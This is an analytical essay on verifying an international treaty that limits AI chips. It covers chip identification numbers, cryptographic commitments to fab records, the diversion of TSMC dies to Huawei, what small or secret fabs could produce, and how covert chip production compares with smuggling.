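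### Numbers burned into the silicon

Looking up a chip requires a number that its owner can't easily change. Many chips already have one, the Electronic Chip ID (ECID), which the fab burns into each die during testing, before the die is packaged. It typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya describes the ECID and infers that TSMC uses either this standard or a similar system of its own and keeps an archive of the results. The inference is very likely correct, since a fab needs such records to trace faults.

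An inspector can read a chip's number through test pins on the circuit board, using a standard adapter and without opening the chip's package. Changing the number is much harder because it is stored in tiny fuses that cannot be restored once blown. Somebody with electrical access could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but writing a different number of their choice would mean opening the package, rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam and resealing it. Laboratories can look for signs of this tampering, and few people could do it to thousands of chips.

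These numbers are especially useful for checking yield because they include the die's position on the wafer. If an inspector found a working chip whose number belonged to a die recorded as destroyed, the fab would have to explain the discrepancy. A number missing from the records, or two chips with the same number, would point to undeclared production. But the fab burns in the numbers itself, so it could cheat by leaving them out or copying them from legitimate chips. Inspectors would notice only if they came across those chips.

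The records also have to be protected against tampering. In August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's 2 nm process secrets, and investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images. nacicankaya argues that insiders with such access might also be able to alter production records, for example to help smugglers. The proposed remedy is for TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the records without revealing them.

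The commitment uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. TSMC would take a fingerprint of each chip's entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one was left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and TSMC would publish only the final fingerprint, the root. Changing any entry would change the root. If an inspector later asked about one chip, TSMC could show that chip's entry and the fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. For 14.4 million chips, the inspector would need about 24 fingerprints and would not have to see the rest of the archive. Web browsers already use the same method to check the certificates of secure websites.

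TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without saying how large the batch was. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets. The records would be more convincing if TSMC started soon, before a dispute gave anyone a reason to rewrite them.

A commitment proves that nobody has changed the records since TSMC published the root, but not that the records were complete. nacicankaya finds this objection contrived, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is a fair answer for chips that already exist, but a much weaker one for chips made under a future treaty, when a state that planned to cheat would have good reason to leave chips out of the records from the start. A commitment also does not show where a chip went after it left the factory. For that, nacicankaya points to a proposal by Zhang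 and Guin (2019) under which each company in the supply chain would sign for a chip when passing it on.

### The dies that reached Huawei

In the largest known diversion of AI dies from a fab, TSMC made large numbers of dies in 2023 and 2024 for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company that presented the design as its own. The dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend processors, although TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US export controls cut Huawei off. The diversion did not involve false yields or missing wafers.

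Estimates of the number vary. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put it at nearly three million, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million, while *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at more than two million. The higher figures are consistent with SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. If each wafer cost about $10,000, that would be 50,000 wafers, and 58 good dies from each would make 2.9 million. This is ten times as many as the fab in the earlier example could hide by misstating its yield.

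Outsiders were slow to grasp the scale of Huawei's purchases. In October 2024, SemiAnalysis reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had bought "thousands" of wafers through Sophgo and other firms, which it considered a fairly low volume compared with SMIC's production for Huawei in China. SemiAnalysis later reported that every Ascend 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, the research firm TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. By September 2025 it was describing a "die bank", a stockpile that had kept Huawei's production going through 2024 and 2025.

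The discovery came when TechInsights took apart a finished Ascend 910B in the autumn of 2024 and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In November, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of 7 nm or better that could be used for AI. By the time US officials blacklisted Sophgo and 15 other Chinese companies in January 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025), Huawei already had the dies.

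Nothing public suggests that TSMC miscounted. Its wafer account could have balanced and its archive could have held a correct number for every die, because the false entry was the customer's name. These records would not have alerted anyone to the fraud, but after the teardown investigators could have used a die's number to trace its lot and then whoever ordered it. The design might have alerted someone earlier. Heim argued that it was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a Chinese company when the dies could so easily be passed on. A treaty requiring each chip to be tracked to a declared data centre, as Scher and colleagues propose, would also have made the fraud harder, since Sophgo would have had to show where nearly three million dies had gone.

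TSMC's penalty was still undecided in August 2026, when a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) called it "potential". SemiAnalysis, however, had written in 2025 that TSMC was already being fined. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, or about $1 billion. TSMC says it can't be certain its chips stay out of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*.

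Before 2025, foundries relied largely on what customers told them about a chip's performance. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a restricted AI chip until a trusted party shows otherwise. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the evidence can come from an approved designer or packaging company, but designers headquartered in China cannot get approval. The test depends partly on the transistor count and on whether the package contains HBM, and a packaging company can check both without taking the customer's word.

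It then became unclear whether the foundry rule still applied. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a related rule on AI exports, which contained the worldwide licence requirement that the foundry rule relied on. In the letter, the committee chairman asked the department to confirm that foundries still had to comply, but said that TSMC and others appeared to be doing so anyway.

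On 19 November 2026 a new rule kept the presumption and gave foundries fewer ways to overcome it when a designer lacks approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Three days later, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reported that TSMC had paused shipments to Chinese chip designers, which threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

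## What a small fab can make

Wafer counts and chip registers don't cover a fab that inspectors don't know exists. A state that built a secret fab would want to keep it small, but a smaller fab can do less. "Small fab" can mean at least four things: a home workshop, a miniature factory for simple chips, a university or pilot line, or a cut-down commercial fab. Only the last is likely to make AI chips in quantity.

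### From a garage to a commercial line

In 2018 Sam Zeloof, an American high-school student, made a working integrated circuit with six transistors in a garage. Three years later Zeloof had put 1,200 transistors on one piece of silicon. Their gates, the parts that switch the current on and off, were 10 µm long. *Second IC :)* compares this chip with Intel's first processor, which used the same technology and had 2,200 transistors.

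The hobbyist Sam Zeloof made 15 chips with 100 transistors each, but confirmed only one as fully working. His wafers cost $45 for 25 and came with the two most delicate layers already in place. He built or repaired much of his equipment, including a broken electron microscope that cost $1,000 to fix, according to PC Perspective's *At 22 Sam Zeloof Has Hand Built A 1200 Transistor Chip* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom* (2026) reports that another hobbyist has since made working memory cells in a garden shed. An H100 has about 67 million times as many transistors as Zeloof's 1,200-transistor piece of silicon.

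Japan's Minimal Fab, developed by the national research institute AIST, is a professional system on nearly as small a scale. Its wafers are only 12.5 mm across, and each machine is meant to finish its step in one minute, according to AIST's *Minimal Fab*. The wafers travel in sealed containers, so the building needs no cleanroom. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million and a floor area of about two tennis courts.

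In a presentation on the project, *デバイスを一つ一つ製造する超小型半導体生産システム･ミニマルファブの開発と今後の展望*, Hara, Ikeda and colleagues (2018) calculate that a line running at one wafer a minute could process at most 43,200 a month. These wafers are so small that 43,200 of them have the same area as about 75 standard ones. An H100 die has more than six times the area of one of these wafers.

The patterns are also far too coarse for AI chips. *Photolithography for Minimal Fab System* (Khumpuang, Maekawa and Hara, 2013) reported a resolution of 1 µm from a maskless exposure that took a few minutes per wafer, and the transistors in the 2018 version of the process had 10 µm gates. Japan's space agency, JAXA, used that version to make a working chip with about 1,000 transistors (*Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System*, 2019). Minimal Fab suits sensors and spacecraft parts,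 and it poses no problem for a treaty on AI chips.

University and pilot lines can make much finer features. NIST's *NanoFab Tool Usage Rates* lists an electron-beam machine at a US government laboratory that writes features as small as 10 nm on wafers up to 200 mm across. Outside users can hire it for about $400 an hour. Researchers in Taiwan have used an electron beam to make a working 16 nm memory cell, but it had only six transistors.

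The most advanced pilot lines are closer to commercial fabs with fewer machines. NanoIC, which opened in February 2026 at the Belgian research centre imec, cost €2.5 billion (Trueman, 2026). Jacobs (2026) reports in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans while eyeing factories* that Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company, has a pilot line with EUV machines and has made working 2 nm prototypes. A small fab that can get the machines can therefore make features as fine as any in the industry.

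A cut-down commercial fab might do without EUV and print everything with DUV. The finest pattern a machine can print in one pass is roughly:

half-pitch = k₁ · λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k₁ depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. For the best DUV machines, which have an NA of 1.35, the smallest half-pitch is 36 nm in theory and about 38 nm in practice, compared with about 13 nm for standard EUV machines.

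A fab can print finer lines with DUV by dividing a dense pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. Two passes can halve the half-pitch to about 19 nm, and more passes can reduce it further. Each pass adds exposure, etching and cleaning steps and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, so costs rise and yields fall. SMIC uses this method on a commercial scale to make Huawei's AI chips.

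Such a fab would need little lithography capacity. Suppose it starts 1,000 wafers a month and each needs 80 exposures, including repeats. One lithography machine averaging 150 exposures an hour around the clock could do all 80,000 in about 22 days. Those wafers would hold about 60,000 H100-sized dies before yield losses.

The rest of the fab doesn't shrink in proportion. When a whole fab cost about $1.5 billion, the trade magazine Solid State Technology explained that a machine with half the throughput doesn't necessarily take up half the space or sell for half the price. NanoIC is the closest cost comparison, though its budget also covers EUV and research. A reasonable guess for a DUV line of this size is $1 billion to $3 billion.

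| Kind of small fab | Smallest features | Wafer | Throughput | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home workshop | 5–10 µm in working transistors | 50 mm or pieces of larger wafers | A few chips per run | Mostly salvaged or home-made equipment |
| Minimal Fab | 1 µm patterns, 10 µm gates | 12.5 mm | At most 43,200 tiny wafers a month, equal in area to about 75 standard ones | From $5.8 million |
| University or pilot line | 10 nm with an electron beam; 2 nm node with EUV | Up to 200 mm at NIST; 300 mm on commercial pilot lines | Single samples to small batches | About $400 an hour for one machine; €2.5 billion for NanoIC |
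| Cut-down DUV line | About 38 nm half-pitch in one pass, 19 nm in two | 300 mm | About 1,000 wafers a month | Perhaps $1–3 billion |

### Why fine patterns are slow to write

A state that couldn't get a modern scanner, the machine that prints patterns through a mask, might try to use electron beams instead, but they are much slower. An electron beam needs no mask and can draw finer features than a DUV machine can print in one pass. However, it has to draw each part of the pattern in turn, while an EUV scanner can print about 5 trillion squares 13 nm wide in one exposure.

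The minimum writing time is:

t = D · A / I

D is the dose, which is the electric charge the resist needs per unit of area. A is the area to be written, and I is the beam current. If the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer, A is about 353 cm², and a dose of 100 µC/cm² requires a total charge of about 35,300 µC. Writing one layer of one wafer would then take 409 days at a current of 1 nA, or about 10 hours at 1 µA.

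A stronger beam is harder to keep narrow because electrons repel one another. Writing speed also depends on how fast the beam can move and switch. NIST's machine can write up to 50 million spots a second, so covering the same area with spots 10 nm apart would take 82 days even with unlimited current.

Compendium's *Semiconductor Processing* gives the throughput of a standard EUV scanner as 180 wafers an hour, or one every 20 seconds. The scanner is nearly 1,800 times faster than the 1 µA beam and 1.8 million times faster than the 1 nA beam. Making only a few chips wouldn't help much, because the 1 nA beam would take almost five days per layer for a single half-covered die the size of an H100, or about three months for twenty fine layers.

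Tennant's law describes how much worse this gets as features shrink. It comes from a survey of lithography methods that Donald Tennant made in the 1990s, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant’s Law Part 2* summarises as:

Aₜ = kₜ · R⁵

The area written per second is Aₜ = kₜR⁵, where R is the resolution (the size of the smallest feature) and kₜ is a constant that rises as technology improves. Halving the feature size therefore makes writing 32 times slower. With the 1995 value of kₜ, 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second, writing a 300 mm wafer would take 19 days at 100 nm and about 5,200 years at 10 nm.

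Two of the five powers are geometry, since halving the width of each spot means four times as many spots. The other three reflect the observation that smaller spots also take longer to write. One reason is that electrons arrive at random. At 100 µC/cm², a 10 nm square receives about 620 electrons, with a typical variation of 4 per cent, while a 5 nm square receives about 160, with a variation of 8 per cent. The machine would need four times the dose to reduce the smaller square's variation to 4 per cent.

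Tennant's law is a pattern in past data, so a new machine could beat it. Optical lithography is largely an exception because a mask prints so many spots at once. Semiconductor Engineering warned that EUV might not be, because the early light sources were dim and fine patterns needed more light. Current EUV scanners, which expose 180 wafers an hour, have overcome much of that problem, but they require some of the most complicated machinery in any factory.

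### Possible shortcuts

An electron-beam machine can write faster by using many beams. *Electron Beam Lithography* (Ramm, 2018) describes a design by the Dutch company Mapper with 65,000 beams and a stated throughput of 10 to 20 wafers an hour. In the example above, 10 wafers an hour would require only about 1.5 nA from each beam. But Mapper's stated feature size was 45 nm, which is coarser than DUV, and the machine had to keep all the beams aligned. A rival design by KLA-Tencor, with about a million beams, needed 20 terabits of pattern data per second. Mapper went bankrupt at the end of 2018, and neither design entered volume production.

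Newer machines have more modest aims. Lapedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, reports on a machine from the American company Multibeam and notes that single-beam machines are too slow for mainstream production. An article in Chip Scale Review (2024) promotes Multibeam's system for making the wiring that joins several chips in a package. In that role, it doesn't replace the scanner that prints the chips themselves.

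In 2022 Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi, since renamed Fab2. The company builds its own machines, from pumps to lithography, and wants to mass-produce complete small fabs that can make prototypes in hours. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* (2026) warns that Fab2's electron beam may take far longer to do one step on a small chip than an EUV scanner takes on a whole wafer. The article also says that Zeloof made features of about 300 nm in a garage. These were probably test patterns, since the transistors in Zeloof's own account are much larger.

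Fab2 still deserves attention from anyone designing an inspection regime because, if it succeeds, a small fab might no longer depend on the few companies that supply the industry's machines. But it would also have to become thousands of times faster before it could make many AI chips.

In nanoimprint lithography, an electron beam writes a master pattern once, and a machine then stamps copies of it into liquid resist. This can be faster than writing the pattern on every wafer with the beam. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine for chipmaking in 2023 and says it can print lines 14 nm wide. Because the stamp touches the wafer, dirt or damage on the stamp can spoil every chip printed afterward.

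Alignment is also difficult. *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* (2017) puts the acceptable error between layers at less than a quarter of the half-pitch, or about 3 nm for a 13 nm pattern. Lapedus says alignment is the method's general weakness and that chipmakers use nanoimprint mainly for niche products. It suits memory chips better than processors, because memory chips have repeating patterns and can work around some defects. Fine lines printed with a stamp are therefore weaker evidence of what a fab can make than a complete processor would be.

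Substrate, an American startup, wants to print chips with X-rays and eventually compete with TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* found its early lithography results impressive for two or three years' work. If the company's claims were correct, the effect would be like cutting the price of the most advanced EUV machine from $400 million to well under $40 million. But SemiAnalysis stressed the gap between a laboratory tool and one that can run all day in a factory, and Substrate acknowledges this gap.

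TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* is more sceptical. It notes that researchers were already printing 1 µm lines with X-rays in the early 1960s, and that EUV displaced DUV in leading fabs 29 years after an analyst first predicted it would. It describes Substrate's achievement as part of one process step among thousands. Silicon Semiconductor (2026) features a more speculative proposal from TAU Systems to use particle accelerators in lithography.

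Even a perfect shortcut in lithography would leave most of the fab to build. Lithography accounts for nearly a third of manufacturing costs, according to *Advancements in Lithography Techniques and Emerging Molecular Strategies for Nanostructure Fabrication* (2025). The rest goes on steps such as depositing films, etching them and checking the results, which a cheap X-ray source would do little to simplify.

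### Why fabs are so large

If small fabs were nearly as good as large ones, somebody would presumably be running them at a profit. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written mostly in 2012 by the pseudonymous Gwern, argues that the economics of chipmaking leave companies little choice but to build large fabs. Gwern was considering whether governments could slow the development of brain emulation by regulating fabs. One objection was that regulation would drive the industry into many small fabs. Gwern replied that these would be so much less efficient that chip progress would slow anyway, which was the purpose of the regulation.

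Rock's law holds that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. A table by Franssila, of Aalto University in Finland, shows the cost of a fab rising from $200,000 in 1957 to $6 billion in 2017, almost exactly one doubling every four years. Gwern thought the cost of a leading fab might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. In March 2026 Tesla and SpaceX announced Terafab, a plant in Texas that could cost up to $119 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. As costs rose, companies dropped out. Gwern cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the 130 nm node and only five at 22/20 nm.

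Rock's law tracks the cost of the fabs that companies chose to build. It is weak evidence of what the smallest workable fab would cost, because the fabs were also getting bigger. Franssila's figures imply that the area of silicon a typical fab processed each month grew about 1,550-fold between 1970 and 2020. The cost of a fab grew about 2,400-fold between 1967 and 2017, before adjusting for inflation, so most of the increase paid for extra capacity.

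A fab probably has a minimum size because it needs at least one of every essential machine. If cost scaled with capacity, a fab with one per cent of the capacity of Franssila's $6 billion fab would cost $60 million. But Gwern gives $50 million as the price of a single top lithography machine in 2012, which would leave $10 million for everything else, including the machines that etch and clean wafers.

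Gwern's other main argument is the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall by a steady percentage each time a producer's total output doubles. The cost of the nth unit is C₁ · n^(−b), where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b depends on how fast the producer learns. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent, a fab with 30 times the total output of a rival will have costs about a third as high. The 20 per cent is only an illustration, but a small fab would have much less experience than a large one. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month takes two and a half years to process as many as a 30,000-wafer fab does in one month.

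Quality improves with experience too. Gwern cites an early computer at Princeton, whose builders found that the most reliable vacuum tubes were the ordinary ones made in the largest numbers. Expensive tubes advertised as long-lasting often did worse. Fab engineers similarly raise yield by finding the causes of defects on thousands of wafers.

Even Minimal Fab, which was designed to escape economies of scale, has run into them. NEDO, Japan's government agency for industrial technology, says that companies with their own lines struggle to keep them fully used, so NEDO has been developing ways to concentrate the equipment at shared sites. Small fabs are cheaper for short runs. SemiMedia reports that 10,000 simple chips would cost $12 each from a Minimal Fab and $95 each on the ordinary market. That advantage disappears when a customer wants hundreds of thousands of identical AI chips.

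### A fab that need not make money

Gwern's argument is weaker for secret fabs, because a state might not care about profit. Suppose it spends $3 billion on a DUV line that starts 1,000 wafers a month for three years. The plant would cost about $83,000 per wafer, before wages and materials. That is roughly eight times the $10,000 or so that Huawei appears to have paid TSMC for each 7 nm wafer, and no commercial foundry could survive with costs that high. But if a third of the H100-sized dies worked, the plant would cost only about $4,200 per good die. Complete H100s have sold for well over $20,000, so a state that couldn't buy AI chips openly might consider this a bargain.

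Gwern compares the cost of a leading fab with that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for $25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars. The comparison shows how expensive fabs have become, but also that a government can spend that much on a secret programme. The cut-down line would cost about a tenth as much.

Gwern considers a government-owned fab, and quotes a 2003 paper by Lieberman on the idea of the US Defense Department building one. Lieberman judged it "both expensive and ineffective". The expense matters little to a state willing to pay. Lieberman thought it would be ineffective because the fab would fall behind after a generation or two if the best research and manufacturing moved abroad. But a secret fab might not have to keep up. If a treaty had halted or capped chip production everywhere, progress at the declared fabs would probably slow too, and a process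 several years old could remain useful.

Money can't remove the other limits so easily. A state could buy a thousand electron-beam machines and still make fewer wafers than one scanner. It could accept poor yields, but it would then need more wafers, and therefore a larger fab, to make the same number of chips. It could shorten the learning period by moving experienced engineers from its declared fabs, but a process often needs adjusting to work with different machines in a different building.

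Gwern sees a similar pattern in nuclear weapons. Several countries have built basic bombs once they knew it was possible, but newcomers have struggled to match the most sophisticated designs, which depend on practical knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Small secret laboratories can make illegal drugs, by contrast, because the chemistry is simple and often a century old. Counterfeit electronics, according to Gwern, usually come from legitimate factories that run extra shifts. This suggests that a state with declared fabs would find it easier to cheat at one of them than to build a small secret one.

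Rapidus is the best recent evidence that a determined state can use public money to build an advanced chip line in about three years, without waiting for profits. Japan launched the company in 2022, and by mid-2025 it had installed EUV machines and begun running test wafers. But Rapidus had IBM's help and bought its machines openly, and in April 2026 it was still aiming to begin mass production in 2027.

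## How much hidden production would matter

A secret fab is worth worrying about only if it adds noticeably to the computing power its owner could get in other ways. Its yearly output is:

H100-equivalents a year = wafers a month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield × performance relative to an H100

Analysts calculate the last factor by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind common in AI, by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this ratio leaves out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software, so two chips with the same ratio can perform very differently in practice.

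### Three sizes of fab

Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes at 7 nm, is a good guide to what a secret fab might produce. Its die is slightly larger than the H100's, and about 60 fit on a wafer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third each. At an assumed yield of 50 per cent, which is probably generous for a new fab, starting 1,000 wafers a month would produce 360,000 working dies a year, equal to about 120,000 H100s.

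An electron-beam laboratory would make very few chips. A 1 nA beam takes about three months to write one die, so ten machines would write about 40 dies a year. If half of those worked, they would be equivalent to six or seven H100s. Even with unlimited beam current, ten machines as fast as NIST's would produce the equivalent of only about 30 H100s a year.

| Case | Wafers a month | Yield | Performance relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents a year |
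|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten electron-beam machines | About 0.05 | 50% | 1/3 | 6–7 |
| Small fab, 7 nm class | 1,000 | 50% | 1/3 | 120,000 |
| Large fab, 7 nm class | 30,000 | 50% | 1/3 | 3.6 million |
| Large fab, H100's own process | 30,000 | 50% | 1 | 10.8 million |

The small fab's output of 120,000 chips a year is large by the standards of a few years ago. That many H100s, running for a hundred days at 40 per cent of peak speed, could do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly twenty times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The fab would also reach the upper end of Baker's threshold for a serious violation, 100,000 chips, in ten months.

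The small fab's output is much less impressive next to what the leading companies have now. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The small fab would need five and a half years to make that many. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If each B300 counts as about two and a half H100s, the United States would match the small fab's yearly output in under three days.

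A secret fab with 1,000 wafer starts a month is more troubling when compared with China's own industry, because it would add between a third and three-quarters to Huawei's expected output in 2026. The same think tank expects Huawei to make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents that year, or very roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points to a similar total. It reports that just under a million of Nvidia's H200s, which are as fast as the H100 on this measure, would be more than twice the comparable chips expected from Chinese fabs this year. The comparison with China's industry also casts some doubt on the formula.

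That estimate is probably too high. For 20,000 wafers a month, about the most that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues thought SMIC would set aside for Huawei, the formula gives 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year, at least six times what the think tank expects. SMIC may be using fewer wafers, but low yields and memory shortages must also explain part of the gap. A small secret fab would face the same problems with less help, so 120,000 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

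### How the answer moves with yield

Each percentage point of yield adds 2,400 H100-equivalents to the small fab's annual output. The fab would make 24,000 a year at a 10 per cent yield and 168,000 at 70 per cent.

If fatal defects land at random, yield depends on the area of the die, A, and the number of defects per unit of area, D:

yield = e^(−A·D)

For an H100-sized die of 8.14 cm², a yield of 50 per cent means about 0.085 fatal defects per square centimetre. If the fab had twice as many, the yield would fall to 25 per cent and the output to 60,000. With four times as many, the yield would be about 6 per cent and the output 15,000. Spare computing blocks, like those on the H100, would reduce these losses a little. Engineers starting up a new line could plausibly have two or four times as many defects as they were aiming for. SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of Huawei's AI die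 by October 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. A fab that starts 12,000 wafers a year would need several years to get as much practice.

A fab with many defects could compensate by making smaller dies. If it had twice the target number of defects but halved the area of each die, the yield would return to 50 per cent and the fab's wafers would again provide 120,000 H100-equivalents a year. However, somebody would then have to package and connect twice as many dies.

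### Memory, packaging and wear

A working die must still be combined with memory to make an AI chip like the H100, which uses five HBM stacks. At that rate, the small fab's 360,000 dies would need 1.8 million stacks a year. On the rough assumptions that each stack has eight memory dies and each wafer yields 500 good ones, this would take about 29,000 wafers a year, or 2,400 a month. A state that wanted to make its own HBM in secret would therefore need a memory fab more than twice the size of its secret logic fab.

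A cheater could try to buy or divert HBM stacks instead, but two or three companies dominate production, and even Huawei struggles to get enough. Patel and colleagues expected HBM to replace dies as the limit on Huawei's output in 2026. A cheater could also use ordinary memory. The chips would still count as the same number of H100-equivalents, since that measure ignores memory, but the processors would spend much of their time waiting for data. How much this matters depends on the workload, and large AI models place especially heavy demands on memory.

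Packaging is another bottleneck, because the small fab would produce nearly 1,000 good dies a day and packaging capacity is scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology lists advance bookings of that capacity among the factors that will affect when Nvidia can ship its H200s. A secret programme could not easily book capacity, so it would need its own packaging plant or the help of a declared one.

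Chips also wear out. In a published defence of its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that failures will shrink any hidden stock over time but admits that it knows of no good estimate of how fast. Suppose 10 per cent fail each year. A hoard of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be down to about 295,000 after five years, while a fab adding 120,000 a year would have built up a stock of about 490,000. The fab's stock would overtake the hoard in the fourth year and eventually level off at around 1.2 million, when each year's failures matched its production.

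### What would escape monitoring anyway

Inspectors would miss some existing chips under any agreement, so a secret fab's output has to be compared with the number of chips they would miss anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's defence predicts that inspectors would find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, but its author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay unmonitored, and says that nobody knows. The small fab could make 10,000 in a month but would need more than four years to make 500,000. It would therefore add greatly to a cheater's hidden stock if monitoring worked very well, and matter much less if monitoring worked badly.

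The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, includes the most detailed public model of a covert project. It recommends a "Plan A" under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI, and each lets the other audit the data centres that hold its chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that inspectors would find the largest sites by their size and power use, and trace the remaining chips through the sales records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. By the model's estimate, they would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's author wrote a small part of Plan A and strongly supports it.

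The model begins with a Chinese effort to divert chips in the year before the deal, which *Additional Research for Plan A* and the discussion below it describe in more detail. If both governments were competent, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent (an 80 per cent range) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, so a hidden share of 1.5 per cent is a pessimistic figure. The median amount is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000, when the world has around 200 million.

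The model then estimates how quickly such a project could advance and the chance that it would be caught first. According to a reply written on the team's behalf in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and about a 10 per cent chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The reply puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then at about 50 per cent, so if these estimates are right, ordinary politics is a greater danger to Plan A than a secret project.

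These numbers describe chips diverted before the deal starts. A fab that began production afterwards would add to them, but at 120,000 chips a year it would need more than twelve years to make the median of 1.5 million, even if none wore out. For new chips, Plan A relies on there being only a few capable factories, with auditors inside them. Astral Codex Ten calls control of the chip supply easy for this reason. That is fair for known factories, but it doesn't address a small new one.

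The team say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog makes a good objection to the conclusion that such a project would not be worth starting. A state might gain from cheating even if its project never succeeded, because the agreement would still have slowed its rival, so a low chance of success is weaker evidence that no state would try.

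### Easier ways to cheat

Smuggling chips is a cheaper way for a state to get hidden computing power than building a secret fab, and it has already worked. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and more than the small fab could make in five years.

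The estimate combines two calculations. For the first, Epoch starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in criminal charges and press investigations to have been diverted or gone missing. It then discounts for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and scales up for undetected smuggling, to reach a median of about 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sells, then adds something for buyers who avoid middlemen, to reach about 700,000.

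The two roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both contain a lot of guesswork. The most important guess is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch puts it at around 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it could be as low as 10 per cent or as high as 80. Estimates by the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk are somewhat lower but well within Epoch's range.

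A single smuggling scheme can supply as many chips as a small secret fab. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch estimates at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If all of it reached China, that scheme alone supplied more than the small fab would make in a year. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, found that restricted chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen.

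Making chips in a secret fab might be cheaper than smuggling them. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, and Epoch notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A $3 billion fab that ran for three years at 50 per cent yield would spend about $8,300 per H100-equivalent, before wages, materials, memory and packaging. If its yield fell below about 24 per cent, servers bought at the manufacturer's price would be cheaper. The servers also include memory and work on arrival, whereas a fab takes years to build and may never work well.

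Stockpiling chips before an agreement looks better still, since buying them may be legal at that point. Some researchers say the H200 policy that the Institute for Security and Technology describes would let Chinese companies buy nearly a million H200s. A state can stockpile dies too. If each of the 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC is worth a third of an H100, together they equal about eight years of the small fab's output. But sellers have records of what they sold, and inspectors could compare those records with the chips in declared data centres to learn how many were missing, though not where they were.

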